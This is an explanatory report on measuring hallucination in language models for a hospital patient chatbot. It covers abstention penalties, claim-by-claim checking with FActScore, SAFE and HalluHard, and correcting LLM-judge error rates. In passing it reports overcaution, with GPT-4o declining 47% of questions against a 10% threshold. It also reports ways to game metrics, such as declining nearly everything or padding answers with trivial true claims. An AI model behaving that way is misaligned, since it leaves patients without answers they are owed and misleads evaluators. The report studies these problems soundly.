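| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58 | 11 | ≈5 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | ≈65 | 50 | ≈17 | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48 | 4 | ≈2 | 46 |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score of any model because it gets so many questions right, but on more than half of the rest it gives a wrong answer instead of declining. With a penalty of 3 instead of 1, Fable 5.2, Carbon and Argon would be nearly tied, with scores of roughly 43, 44 and 42. With a penalty of 9, Argon would lead with about 29, Carbon would have about 17, and Fable 5.2 would fall to about −29. These estimates assume the models would answer the same questions, but they might decline more if the prompt stated the higher penalty. The hospital should therefore recalculate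 the ranking with its own penalty before it chooses a model from this table.

*Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports the lowest rate of any model that gets at least 45% of the questions right. The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that Carbon did not get right. It is not the share of all Carbon's answers that are wrong, and it does not mean that the other 95.8% are right. If Carbon got 45 of every 100 questions right, it gave wrong answers to about 2.3 of the other 55, and to fewer if it got more right. The 4.2% figure is consistent with the 4% that Artificial Analysis lists for Carbon at medium effort. At high effort, the rate is 11%.

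The 4.2% rate also doesn't predict how often Carbon would mislead a patient. The test's questions are meant to be answerable from memory only by an expert, whereas the hospital's chatbot has documents to work from. The rate can also change with the questions. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports a rate for Argon of 15% on the old question set and 4% on the revised one, although its accuracy was nearly the same on both (50% and 48%).

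A model can also get a low hallucination rate by declining nearly everything. The third-lowest rate on the revised test, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a model small enough to run on a phone. In earlier results, Artificial Analysis listed an even smaller model, MiniCPM5-1B, at 1%. Models this small are unlikely to know many of the answers, so they presumably decline often. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero and a net score of zero, and that net score would have placed it fourth among the 36 models Jackson and colleagues tested.

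Artificial Analysis now includes both accuracy and the hallucination rate in its overall Intelligence Index. Accuracy is worth 10 of the 100 points and avoiding hallucination is worth 5, so a model that declined every question would still get those 5 points.

### Do models follow a stated rule?

Kalai and colleagues tested their proposal on four leading models with the SimpleQA questions. They also tested a simple way to reduce hallucination: the model answers twice, checks whether the two answers agree, and declines if they don't. The table gives points per hundred questions, and the net scores use a penalty of 1.

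| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Accuracy, no rule, with the check | Net score, no rule stated | Net score, rule stated | Net score, rule stated, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 43 | 46 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 5 | 18 | 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 2 | 22 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 7 | 14 | 17 |

The check lowers every model's accuracy, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it, but it raises every score under the stated rule. Stating the rule also helps without the check, most of all for Grok 4, which gains 20 points. GPT-5, though, scored higher with the check alone (a net score of 28) than with the rule alone.

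Results were worse at higher penalties. The stated rule mostly led the models to decline more as the threshold rose, but they were still badly overconfident and answered far too many questions. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by declining every question.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, asked whether models that decline more are really following the threshold. The main tests used small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: four model families, each at three stages of training. All twelve versions answered the same 500 factual questions, with and without one extra line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain". These are the average shares of questions they declined:

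| Prompt | No rule stated | *t* = 0.5 | *t* = 0.75 | *t* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At *t* = 0.75, the extra line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. When the threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.9, abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it, although a higher threshold should have raised abstention or left it unchanged.

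Abstention had little room to rise, since it was already 93% at *t* = 0.5. But Moon also tested four other open models that declined between 38% and 66% of the questions with the line, and their abstention rose by at most 3.4 points. Other wording changes had large effects. Abstention was 9% at *t* = 0.75 with a request to keep the reply to a few words, and 55% with permission to say "I don't know" and no threshold.

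Individual decisions were often inconsistent as well. If a model declines a question when it needs to be 50% sure, it should also decline when it needs to be 90% sure. The versions broke this pattern on an average of 13.5% of the questions, and one did so on 40%. Moon then gave the models the probability that their answer was correct, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the twelve versions averaged 0.037.

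These results show that a high abstention rate is poor evidence that a model is following a stated threshold. They don't overturn the finding that leading models respond to one, because Moon's largest models had 32 billion parameters and none was a frontier model. The hospital can check whether its chatbot follows the stated threshold by running the same questions at several thresholds. The share of questions answered should fall as the threshold rises, and the chatbot should not answer a question at 0.9 that it declined at 0.5.

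### Calibration, and the cost of declining too much

To apply a threshold, a model needs a usable estimate of its chance of being right. Its confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right, so that about 75% of the answers it gives with 75% confidence are correct. Some benchmarks report calibration error, but Kalai and colleagues warn against using it to measure hallucination. A model that always stated 0% confidence would be perfectly calibrated if all its answers were wrong, and would have the worst possible calibration error if they were all right.

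Calibration is still useful for deciding when to decline, and software outside the model can compare the model's confidence with a threshold. Suppose the hospital tests its chatbot on questions with known answers and finds that only 70% of its answers are right when it reports 95% confidence. The software then treats a reported 95% as 70%. If the threshold is 75%, the software withholds the answer and refers the patient to a nurse.

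Moon tried a version of this in which each model answered every question and then judged whether its own answer was true. Moon converted the probability the model gave to "true" into an estimated chance of being right. At *t* = 0.5, this method kept answers to 46% of the questions, and 71% of those answers were right. With the "I abstain" line in the prompt instead, the models answered only 7% of the questions, and 82% of those answers were right.

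If a hospital's patients asked 1,000 questions, the "I abstain" line would give about 57 right answers and 13 wrong ones, and leave 930 questions for the nurses. The outside threshold would give about 327 right answers and 133 wrong ones, and leave 540. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, the outside threshold is better, scoring 194 points against 44. With a penalty of 3, the outside threshold would score −72 against 18, so the hospital would need to raise that threshold too.

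Neither score penalizes a declined question. That may be fair if a nurse replies within minutes, but a patient who gets no answer at six in the morning may drink something and have the operation postponed. The hospital could subtract a penalty for each declined question, and it should in any case report how many questions the chatbot declined even though the approved articles answered them. Larger models can be too cautious as well. Moon cites a study in which GPT-4o declined 47% of questions even though its instructions set the threshold at only 10%.

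The conversion from reported confidence to real chances may not carry over to new questions. When Moon worked it out on TriviaQA's quiz questions and applied it to PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, the method scored worse at *t* = 0.75 than declining everything. The hospital should therefore work out the conversion on its own patients' questions. It won't need thousands to begin with. For one of Moon's models, 200 labelled questions were enough to beat declining everything at that threshold, though 100 were too few.

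## Checking long answers claim by claim

A short answer is usually right or wrong as a whole, but a long answer can be partly right. For example, a chatbot explaining how to prepare for surgery can give four sound pieces of advice and invent a fifth that is dangerous. Evaluators therefore split long answers into atomic claims, short statements that they can check one at a time, and count how many are supported.

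### From a paragraph to a percentage

A patient whose operation is at 8 a.m. asks the hospital's chatbot about food, drink and tablets. It replies: "Stop eating at midnight. You can drink water until 6 a.m., but it should be still, not sparkling. Take your usual tablets with a sip of it, except blood thinners, which you must stop five days before."

The evaluator, or more often a language model given instructions, first splits this reply into five claims, then rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone. In "Take your usual tablets with a sip of it", the meaning of "it" comes from the previous sentence, and an important exception appears in the next few words. The self-contained version is "Before a morning operation, patients should take their usual tablets, other than blood thinners, with a sip of water."

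The evaluator then chooses the evidence to check each claim against. Reusing the passages that the chatbot received shows whether it kept to them. Searching all the approved articles again, with the claim as the query, shows whether any of them supports the claim. A claim can fail the first check and pass the second if the chatbot learned it in training and the original search missed the article that supports it.

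The evaluator then compares each claim with what it found:

| Claim (shortened) | What the articles contain | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Stop eating at midnight | The same advice | supported |
| Drink water until 6 a.m. | Water until two hours before the operation | supported |
| The water should be still | Nothing about sparkling water | unsupported |
| Take usual tablets, except blood thinners | The same advice | supported |
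| Stop blood thinners five days before | "Ask the clinic when to stop blood thinners" | unsupported |

Three of the five claims are supported, so the answer scores 60%. The last unsupported claim is the more serious of the two, because different blood thinners need different intervals.

An evaluator can combine many answers into a rate for the whole system in more than one way. Suppose the first answer has 2 unsupported claims out of 5 and a second has 1 out of 20. Pooling the claims gives 3 unsupported out of 25, or 12%. Averaging the two answers' rates, 40% and 5%, gives 22.5%. The share of answers with at least one unsupported claim is 100%. Pooling gives longer answers more weight, while averaging weights every patient's answer equally.

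### FActScore, SAFE and the problem of short answers

The method took its present form in *FActScore* (2023), which scores an answer *y* as

f(*y*) = (claims in *y* that the knowledge source supports) / (all claims in *y*)

A model's FActScore is the average of f(*y*) over the prompts the model responds to. The formula includes a knowledge source because one collection may support a claim that another does not.

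*OpenFActScore* (2025), a version built from open models, sets out three assumptions behind the formula: nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, every claim matters equally, and the pieces of information in the source do not conflict or overlap. The hospital can't rely on any of them. Its articles may include an old leaflet that contradicts a new one, and a wrong date for stopping blood thinners matters far more than a mistake about sparkling water.

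FActScore measures precision but not recall, so a model can raise its score by writing less. It can also raise its score by declining hard prompts, because the average includes only the prompts it answers. A model that declines 90 of 100 prompts and answers the other ten perfectly scores 100%.

Wei, Yang and colleagues addressed the first of these problems in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024). They wrote LongFact, a set of prompts that call for long factual answers, and SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, to grade the answers. In SAFE, a language model splits the answer, makes each claim self-contained and discards those irrelevant to the question. For the rest, it sends queries to Google and decides from the results whether each claim has support. With *S* supported and *N* unsupported claims, the score is:

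precision *P* = *S* / (*S* + *N*)

recall *R* = *S* / *K*, with a maximum of 1

F1@*K* = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Here *K* is the number of supported claims that a reader is supposed to want. If no claim has support, the score is zero.

If one model writes ten claims, all supported, and another writes 60 supported claims and 10 unsupported ones, the first has higher precision, 100% to 86%. At *K* = 64, however, the first model's recall is only 10/64, or 16%, and its F1 score is 0.27, against 0.90 for the second. At *K* = 10, both have full recall, and the first model has the higher F1 score, 1.00 to 0.92. The ranking depends on *K*, so a score means little unless *K* is reported with it.

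Bang and colleagues quote results that show the same trade-off in real models of that period. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, 92.8%, but an F1@64 of only 73.5. These figures imply a recall of about 61%, or about 39 supported claims per answer. GPT-4 Turbo had the highest F1@64, 95.0, but its F1@178 was 66.4.

This kind of recall counts any supported claim towards *K*, so a chatbot could reach the target with true statements about the history of anaesthesia and never mention fasting. For its own questions, the hospital can do better by listing the facts each answer must contain, as Lee and colleagues did, and checking how many appear.

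### HalluHard: two verdicts on every citation

SAFE looks for any evidence on the web that supports a claim. HalluHard, the benchmark by Fan and colleagues, instead checks the source that the model cites. Its 950 opening questions include 250 about legal cases, 250 about research, 250 about medical guidelines and 200 about coding, according to the project's online *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard*.

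In the three domains other than coding, the tested model must cite a source in the text for each factual claim. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, for three turns in all. Software picks out the claims that have citations, ignoring expressions of doubt and sources that the model merely lists. It then randomly selects five claims from each reply for checking.

The judge, a small GPT-5 model with web search, decides separately whether each claim's source exists and matches the citation, and whether the source supports the claim. For a court case, the judge has to confirm every detail in the citation, such as the names of the parties, the volume, the page and the year, and one wrong detail fails the citation. To check support, the pipeline opens the full text where it can, including PDFs. Partial support counts as a failure, and a claim whose source doesn't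 exist fails both checks.

A citation can pass because the source is real even though the claim fails, as when a model cites the paper on SimpleQA for a detail that the paper contradicts.

This example also shows that the size of a claim affects the score. The model wrote that SimpleQA "gathers challenging fact-seeking questions that cover diverse topics and time-sensitive knowledge". FActScore's method would split this sentence into at least three claims: the questions are challenging, they cover diverse topics, and they cover time-sensitive knowledge. Two of those are true, so the sentence would score 67%. HalluHard counts the whole cited statement as one claim, which fails. Its hallucination rates will therefore tend to be higher than those from a method that uses smaller claims, even for the same text.

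In coding, the pipeline judges whole replies instead of individual claims. It flags a reply if it finds an invented package, a wrong installation instruction or a misused function.

### What HalluHard found

Fan and colleagues ran 100 conversations in each of the citation domains, which gives up to 1,500 claims per domain for each model, and all 200 conversations in coding. These are some of the hallucination rates, in percent of claims for the first three domains and percent of replies for coding:

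| Model | Legal cases | Research | Medical guidelines | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0 | 84.1 | 85.9 | 31.7 | 61.9 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 55.7 | 88.6 | 88.1 | 74.6 | 76.8 |
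| GPT-5-nano | 77.3 | 96.9 | 95.3 | 71.0 | 85.1 |

The newest of these models came out in December 2025, so the table is a poor guide to the best current ones. The averages mix shares of claims with shares of replies, so the individual columns are more informative. With search, Claude Opus 4.5 still failed on 29% of its cited medical claims. That is a good reason not to treat a citation as proof, though it isn't an estimate for the hospital's chatbot, which answers from approved articles rather than the open web.

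Search helped most with research and medical questions. It made little difference to GPT-5.2-thinking on legal cases, where the rate rose by two points, and Claude Opus 4.5 did slightly worse at coding with search.

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues also report the two verdicts separately. Because a missing source fails both checks, subtracting one rate from the other gives roughly the share of claims that cite a real source for something it does not support:

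| Model | Source missing or wrong | Claim unsupported | Real source, unsupported claim (≈) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 45.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 45.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 22.5% |

Search removed most of the bad references in both models, but in GPT-5.2-thinking it barely changed the share of claims that misreport a real source. Checking only that the cited papers exist would show a large improvement but miss the misreported claims, which are the larger problem.

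The difference between the two models may come partly from what they cite. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from their search results. GPT cited papers more often, while Claude cited many more encyclopaedic sources, which are easier to read in full. So Claude's lower rate doesn't necessarily mean that it reports a given paper more faithfully.

More reasoning also had mixed effects. On legal cases without search, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate fell from 46.4% with reasoning turned off to 25.7% at high effort, although it was higher at medium effort (33.5%) than at low (28.8%). Claude Opus 4.5's rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting. But it cited more at high effort, and the sample grew from 1,184 claims at low effort to 1,454. At those rates, hallucinated claims rose from about 550 to about 650, even though the percentage fell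 slightly.

Hallucinations rose over later turns only in the three citation domains. Fan and colleagues attribute the rise to models building on their own mistakes. On research questions, GPT-5.2 repeated 34 of its 166 incorrect first-turn references (20%) in later turns, and Claude Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256 (4%), so literal repetition can explain only part of the rise. In coding, the hallucination rate fell, probably because conversations that began with building a whole program moved on to fixing a single function.

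Obscure subjects seem riskier than invented ones. In a separate experiment with 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues asked models about real but little-known things, such as papers with fewer than 50 citations, and about invented papers and artworks. The models were more likely to decline to answer questions about the invented items. A plausible explanation is that the training data contains some information about a little-known paper, enough for a model to attempt an answer but too little for it to answer correctly. A hospital evaluating a model would therefore get a better test by asking about a rare drug than about a fictitious one.

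### Entailment models and LLM judges

Entailment models are attractive for checking support mainly because they are fast. A guardrail has to finish its check while the patient waits for an answer, a time limit that HalluHard's judge doesn't have.

An entailment model scores each pair of passage and claim separately, so checking five claims against ten retrieved passages means scoring 50 pairs. A small model can score them all in one batch, usually in well under a second on suitable hardware. The software then keeps the highest score for each claim.

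Scoring passages one at a time can miss support that is spread across several. If one passage allows water until two hours before the operation and another gives the operation time as 8 a.m., neither alone implies "You can drink water until 6 a.m." An LLM judge can read both together, but it then has to process more text. If the passages total 3,000 words, checking five claims one by one means reading 15,000 words of evidence. Checking all five in a single prompt cuts that to 3,000, but the verdict on one claim may then influence the others.

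For HalluHard's judge, searching adds about $0.11 per ten replies to the cost of running the language model. According to Fan and colleagues, the total is about a third of the cost of a judge that uses OpenAI's own web search, and the two take roughly the same time. Both judges are still cheap compared with human annotators. Wei, Yang and colleagues calculated that SAFE cost less than a twentieth as much as human annotation.

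Kenthapadi and colleagues warned that entailment models struggle with time, negation and quantities. Here is a claim of each kind, with the mistake that a checker would make if it relied too much on shared words:

| Difficulty | Passage | Claim | Mistaken verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | A 2019 leaflet: "Drink nothing after midnight." (A 2026 leaflet allows water.) | "The latest advice is to drink nothing after midnight." | supported, by the 2019 leaflet |
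| Negation | "Do not stop your beta blockers before surgery." | "Stop your beta blockers before surgery." | supported |
| Quantifier | "Most patients go home the same day." | "All patients go home the same day." | supported |

The time example is difficult because an entailment model given only the 2019 leaflet cannot detect that a later one exists. An LLM judge given both leaflets can use their dates to identify the newer one, but it will also fail if the software has stripped out the dates. The other two examples require only careful reading, and a strong LLM judge should usually get them right.

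The hospital can test this before choosing. It takes 50 claims that its articles support, makes a second version of each with one small change, such as adding "not" or replacing "most" with "all", and runs both versions through the checker. A checker that accepts 48 of the originals but also 20 of the altered claims misses 40% of these errors, even if its overall accuracy looks good.

Using the entailment model and the LLM judge together is cheaper. If the entailment model gives a clear score on 850 of 1,000 claims, the LLM judge needs to read only the other 150. The saving is worthwhile only if those clear scores are correct, so the hospital should send drug doses and any claim containing "not", "all" or "latest" to the LLM judge whatever the score.

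### How far graders and people agree

*FaithBench*, whose annotators often disagreed about benign additions, also tests automatic checkers. It contains human-annotated summaries by ten language models from eight families, selected as difficult cases because popular hallucination detectors had disagreed about them. Even the best detectors reached an accuracy of only about 50%, which is what random guessing between two verdicts would achieve.

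That figure is weak evidence of how well detectors do on ordinary summaries, because the selection removed the cases that they all found easy. But it does undermine the common practice of running several detectors and trusting the majority, since none of them was reliable on the cases where they disagreed.

Disagreement about citations can be just as common. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) studied 45 systems entered in a shared evaluation at TREC, a long-running series of tests of search technology. The systems answered questions on 36 topics and cited passages. Human assessors and GPT-4o then rated each sentence as fully, partially or not supported by the passage it cited.

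The assessors' ratings matched GPT-4o's exactly in 56% of cases when they worked from scratch, and in 72% when they started from GPT-4o's rating and corrected it. Some of the increase may come from the model's rating helping people notice things, and some may come from people deferring to it, but the agreement figure can't separate the two. The 56% doesn't measure GPT-4o's accuracy either, because when an independent person re-examined disagreements, their ratings were closer to GPT-4o's than to the original assessor's.

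Wei, Yang and colleagues had seen something similar with SAFE. It agreed with crowdworkers on 72% of about 16,000 claims, and when they examined 100 of the disagreements, they judged SAFE right in 76. Labels from hurried annotators are therefore an unreliable standard, and low agreement with them doesn't prove that the automated checker is wrong.

Fan and colleagues compared HalluHard's judge with two postgraduates who had checked ten research replies by hand. The software found all 120 claims that both postgraduates had found, plus seven valid ones that one or both had missed and one that it should have left out. The judge's verdicts matched theirs about 88% of the time. For legal cases, one person reviewed 100 of the judge's decisions and agreed with 94% of those on whether the source existed and 86% of those on whether it supported the claim. This person was reviewing verdicts already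 made, as in the TREC condition with the higher agreement, so the legal figures may be somewhat too high.

Many of the remaining disputes were about strictness. The judge rejected one reference because the article ran to page 645 and the citation ended at 644. It rejected a claim about a book on learning because the model had added sample physics-class questions that are not in the book, though another automatic judge accepted them as illustrations. It made the opposite mistake in a trademark case about the name "Fish-Fri", where it accepted a broad rule about puns that, according to the human reviewer, the court never stated. The two people who checked the research questions also disagreed about strictness, because one wanted the source's own terms while the other accepted the same idea in different words.

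Clearer instructions could settle some of this. The hospital might accept a paraphrase of general advice but require an exact match for doses and times. Any remaining errors will shift the measured rate, so evaluators correct it with a hand-checked sample.

### Finding the faulty words

Someone correcting an answer needs to know which words are wrong, so FaithBench's annotators marked the faulty part of each summary and any related text in the source.

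To score an automatic checker, the evaluator compares the words it marks with the words a person marked. In the reply about tablets, the person might mark the three words "five days before", while the checker marks the six words "you must stop five days before". The checker found all three faulty words, so its recall is 1, but half of the words it marked were correct, so its precision is 0.5 and its F1 score is 0.67. A reader would probably find the longer mark just as useful, or more so. Small differences in word-level scores may therefore reflect habits about where to start and end a mark, and evaluators often give credit for any substantial overlap.

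Cao and colleagues avoided most of this trouble by labelling only names, dates, numbers and similar items, because it is clear where these start and end. But such labels miss unsupported verbs, as "proved" may be in "the trial *proved* that fasting helps". Omissions are even harder to label because there are no words to mark. An evaluator needs a list of required facts to notice, for example, that the chatbot left out the warning about blood thinners.

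### How the count can mislead

Splitting can change what a claim means. If the software shortens the advice on tablets to "Patients should take their usual tablets before surgery", it drops the exception for blood thinners, and the checker will mark the claim as false even though the original sentence was correct. Splitting may also turn "Some people believe that fasting from noon is safer" into "Fasting from noon is safer", which the chatbot never claimed.

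In HalluHard's coding questions, a model may define a function in one part of its reply and call it in another. A judge that sees only the call will search the web, find no such function and wrongly report that the model invented it. Fan and colleagues therefore gave the judge the whole reply for coding questions. In other domains, the simplest safeguard is to show the judge both the rewritten claim and the paragraph it came from.

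Trivial claims lower the rate of unsupported claims without making the answer safer. The hospital's reply had two unsupported claims out of five, or 40%. If the chatbot adds 15 statements such as "Your operation will take place in a hospital", and the articles support them all, the rate falls to 2 in 20, or 10%, but the patient still has the same wrong advice about blood thinners. The rate can also fall if the splitting software cuts supported sentences into smaller pieces than unsupported ones.

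One remedy is to weight claims by the harm they could do. If the wrong date for blood thinners counts as 10 and every other claim as 1, then 11 of the padded answer's 29 points are unsupported, or 38%. The weights are a matter of judgment, so the hospital should ask its clinicians to set them before anyone sees the results. It could also report the share of answers with at least one dangerous error, which padding cannot reduce.

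Checking five random claims from each reply stops long replies from dominating the total. Fan and colleagues suggest that it also keeps models comparable when some write less than others. But the sample only estimates the share of all claims in the reply that fail, so a model that leaves out information and writes only a few safe claims still gets a low failure rate.

Evidence can be too short to settle a claim. SAFE relies on the snippets that a search engine displays, which are a sentence or two from each page. One HalluHard claim concerned the effect of leptoquarks, which are hypothetical particles, on a rare type of decay. The cited review discusses this effect in detail, but the snippets showed only that it was a general review of the subject, so SAFE's method rejected the claim. HalluHard's judge opened the full text and accepted the claim. Missing context explained half of the cases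 in which HalluHard's judge was right about support and SAFE was wrong. Snippets can also make an unsupported claim look supported, if the next sentence on the page withdraws what the snippet says.

Some claims remain unsettled even after a proper search, because the source sits behind a paywall or the website is down. Out of 100 claims, say, 60 have support, 20 do not, and the checker cannot open the source for the other 20. The hallucination rate then depends on what the evaluator does with them:

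| Treatment of the 20 unsettled claims | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as sound | 20 / 100 | 20% |
| Drop them | 20 / 80 | 25% |
| Count them as failures | 40 / 100 | 40% |

HalluHard instructs its judge for legal questions to record "no hallucination" when a technical problem blocks access to the source, but to fail a citation that is too vague to identify. The first rule is fair to a model that cites a genuine article on a broken website, but it also favours a model that tends to cite sources nobody can open. SAFE discards claims it considers irrelevant to the question before checking them, so a false but off-topic remark does not affect its precision score.

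In the hospital, every source is an approved article that the checker can open, so technical failures should be rare. That makes the third row the sensible rule, because a patient can't trace a claim to an article if the software can't.

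## Checking the grader and putting error bars on the result

Suppose the hospital's LLM judge flags 12% of the chatbot's answers as containing claims the approved articles do not support. Some of those flags will be false alarms, and some bad answers will have passed. Before reporting a failure rate, the hospital has to find out how often the judge makes each kind of mistake and how much the result might change with a different set of questions.

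### Labelling a sample by hand

The hospital first draws 400 answers at random, and two anaesthetists label each one "failing" or "sound" using the same written instructions. Neither sees the judge's verdicts or the other's labels. In the TREC study, assessors matched GPT-4o's ratings far more often when they saw those ratings first, so showing the verdicts could make the judge look better than it is.

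| | Second anaesthetist: failing | Second anaesthetist: sound |
|---|---|---|
| **First anaesthetist: failing** | 24 | 12 |
| **First anaesthetist: sound** | 12 | 352 |

The two anaesthetists agree on 376 of the 400 answers, or 94%. But each labelled 9% of the answers as failing, and two people labelling at random in those proportions would still agree on 0.09² + 0.91², or 83.6%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which gives (0.94 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836) = 0.63. The disagreement is easier to see in the table. Of the 48 answers that at least one anaesthetist labelled as failing, both labelled only 24 as failing. A third clinician settles the 24 disputed answers, and the hospital rewrites any instructions that caused the disputes.

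The settled labels are the standard for checking the judge, but raw agreement with them is a poor measure when failures are rare. If 4% of answers fail, a judge that passes everything agrees with the labels 96% of the time and finds no failures at all. Kappa would be zero for that judge, but kappa has its own problem, because it changes with the failure rate even if the judge does not. These are the figures for a judge that always flags 80% of failing answers and passes 95% of sound ones:

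| Share of answers that fail | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87.5% | 0.75 |
| 10% | 93.5% | 0.68 |
| 2% | 94.7% | 0.36 |

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies that used LLM judges on medical tasks. Thirteen of the studies reported raw agreement with experts, which ranged from 66% to 96% with a median of 83%. Ten reported kappa, which ranged from 0.59 to 0.88. In one study, raw agreement was 80% but kappa was only 0.59. The choice of human standard also mattered. One judge agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases but with the majority of experts in only 51%.

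The hospital should therefore report sensitivity, the share of failing answers that the judge flags, and specificity, the share of sound answers that it passes. A random sample may contain too few failures to estimate sensitivity well. If the judge has already graded 10,000 answers, the hospital can instead label 200 that it flagged and 200 that it passed:

| Judge's verdict | All answers | Labelled | Failing among those labelled | Estimated failing in total |
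|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,200 | 200 | 124 (62%) | 744 |
| Passed | 8,800 | 200 | 4 (2%) | 176 |

Scaling each row of labelled answers back up to its share of all answers gives a sensitivity of 744/920, or 81%. The labelled answers alone give 124/128, or 97%, which is too high because flagged answers make up half of this sample but only 12% of all answers. The 81% estimate is still rough because it depends on just four failures among the passed answers. The true failure rate among passed answers could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8% to 5%, which would put sensitivity between about 92% and 63%.

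### From the flagged share to the failure rate

The judge flags some failing answers and some sound ones, so:

flagged share = failure rate × sensitivity + (1 − failure rate) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain the failure rate gives:

flagged share = failure rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

Solving for the failure rate gives:

failure rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

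Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges. Its formulas estimate accuracy and treat a correct answer as the positive case, so anyone who uses them for a failure rate has to swap sensitivity and specificity.

Suppose sensitivity is 0.80 and specificity is 0.95. If the judge flags 12% of answers, the estimated failure rate is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07/0.75, or about 9.3%. If it flags 6%, the estimate is 0.01/0.75, or about 1.3%. For every 1,000 answers, this means:

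| Flagged | Estimated failing | Failing answers flagged | Sound answers flagged | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 93 | 75 | 45 | 38% |
| 60 | 13 | 11 | 49 | 82% |

The flagged share halves, but the estimated failure rate falls to a seventh. In the second case, most flags are false because the judge wrongly flags 5% of the many sound answers. A clinician who reviewed the 60 flagged answers would find only about 11 real failures.

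The raw share can overstate or understate the failure rate. For this judge, the two kinds of mistake cancel out when exactly 20% of answers fail. Above 20%, the judge wrongly passes more answers than it wrongly fails, so the raw share is too low.

The corrected rate is less certain than the raw one, because sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates. Lee and colleagues give a formula for its variance. With *r* for the failure rate, *p* for the flagged share of *n* graded answers, and sensitivity *Se* and specificity *Sp* measured on *a* failing and *b* sound answers, it is:

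variance = [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *r*² × *Se*(1 − *Se*)/*a* + (1 − *r*)² × *Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/*b*] / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)²

Suppose the judge has graded 2,000 answers, and people have labelled 100 failing and 300 sound ones to measure the judge's error rates. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated studies. It extends roughly 1.96 times the square root of the variance on either side of the estimate. Here, the interval that accounts for the judge's mistakes is 9.3% ± 3.7 points. Ignoring those mistakes would give a narrower interval, 12% ± 1.4 points, that excludes the corrected estimate of 9.3%.

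About two-thirds of the variance before the division comes from uncertainty about specificity. Grading millions more answers would narrow the interval only to ± 3.1 points, so the hospital would do better to label additional sound answers. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten answers of each kind first and using the results to decide where more labels would help most. When the judge flags only 6% of answers, the interval runs from zero to about 4.9%, and the hospital can't tell whether failures are almost absent or close to its 5% limit.

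### When the correction fails

The correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's *J*. *J* is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that flags failing and sound answers equally often, whose verdicts contain no information about the failure rate. At *J* = 0.1, an error of one percentage point in the flagged share becomes a ten-point error in the result. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) therefore states the formula only for judges that do better than random guessing.

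A negative result is another sign of trouble. The example judge should flag at least 5% of answers even if none of them fail. If it flags 3%, the formula gives a failure rate of −2.7%. Chance could produce this in a small test, but in a large one it probably means the judge's specificity on these answers is higher than the hospital measured.

Out-of-date error rates are harder to notice. Suppose the hospital moves its chatbot to a new model that makes just as many mistakes but writes more persuasively, and the judge's sensitivity falls to 0.60 while its specificity rises to 0.97. The true failure rate is still 9.3%, but the judge now flags only 8.3% of answers. The formula with the old error rates gives 4.4%, so the hospital would wrongly conclude that the new model fails about half as often as the old one.

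### Combining a few human labels with many machine labels

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from the human labels and uses the judge to adjust them. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the formula for a later version called PPI++, which for a failure rate is:

estimate = human failure rate in the labelled sample + λ × (flagged share of all answers − flagged share of the labelled sample)

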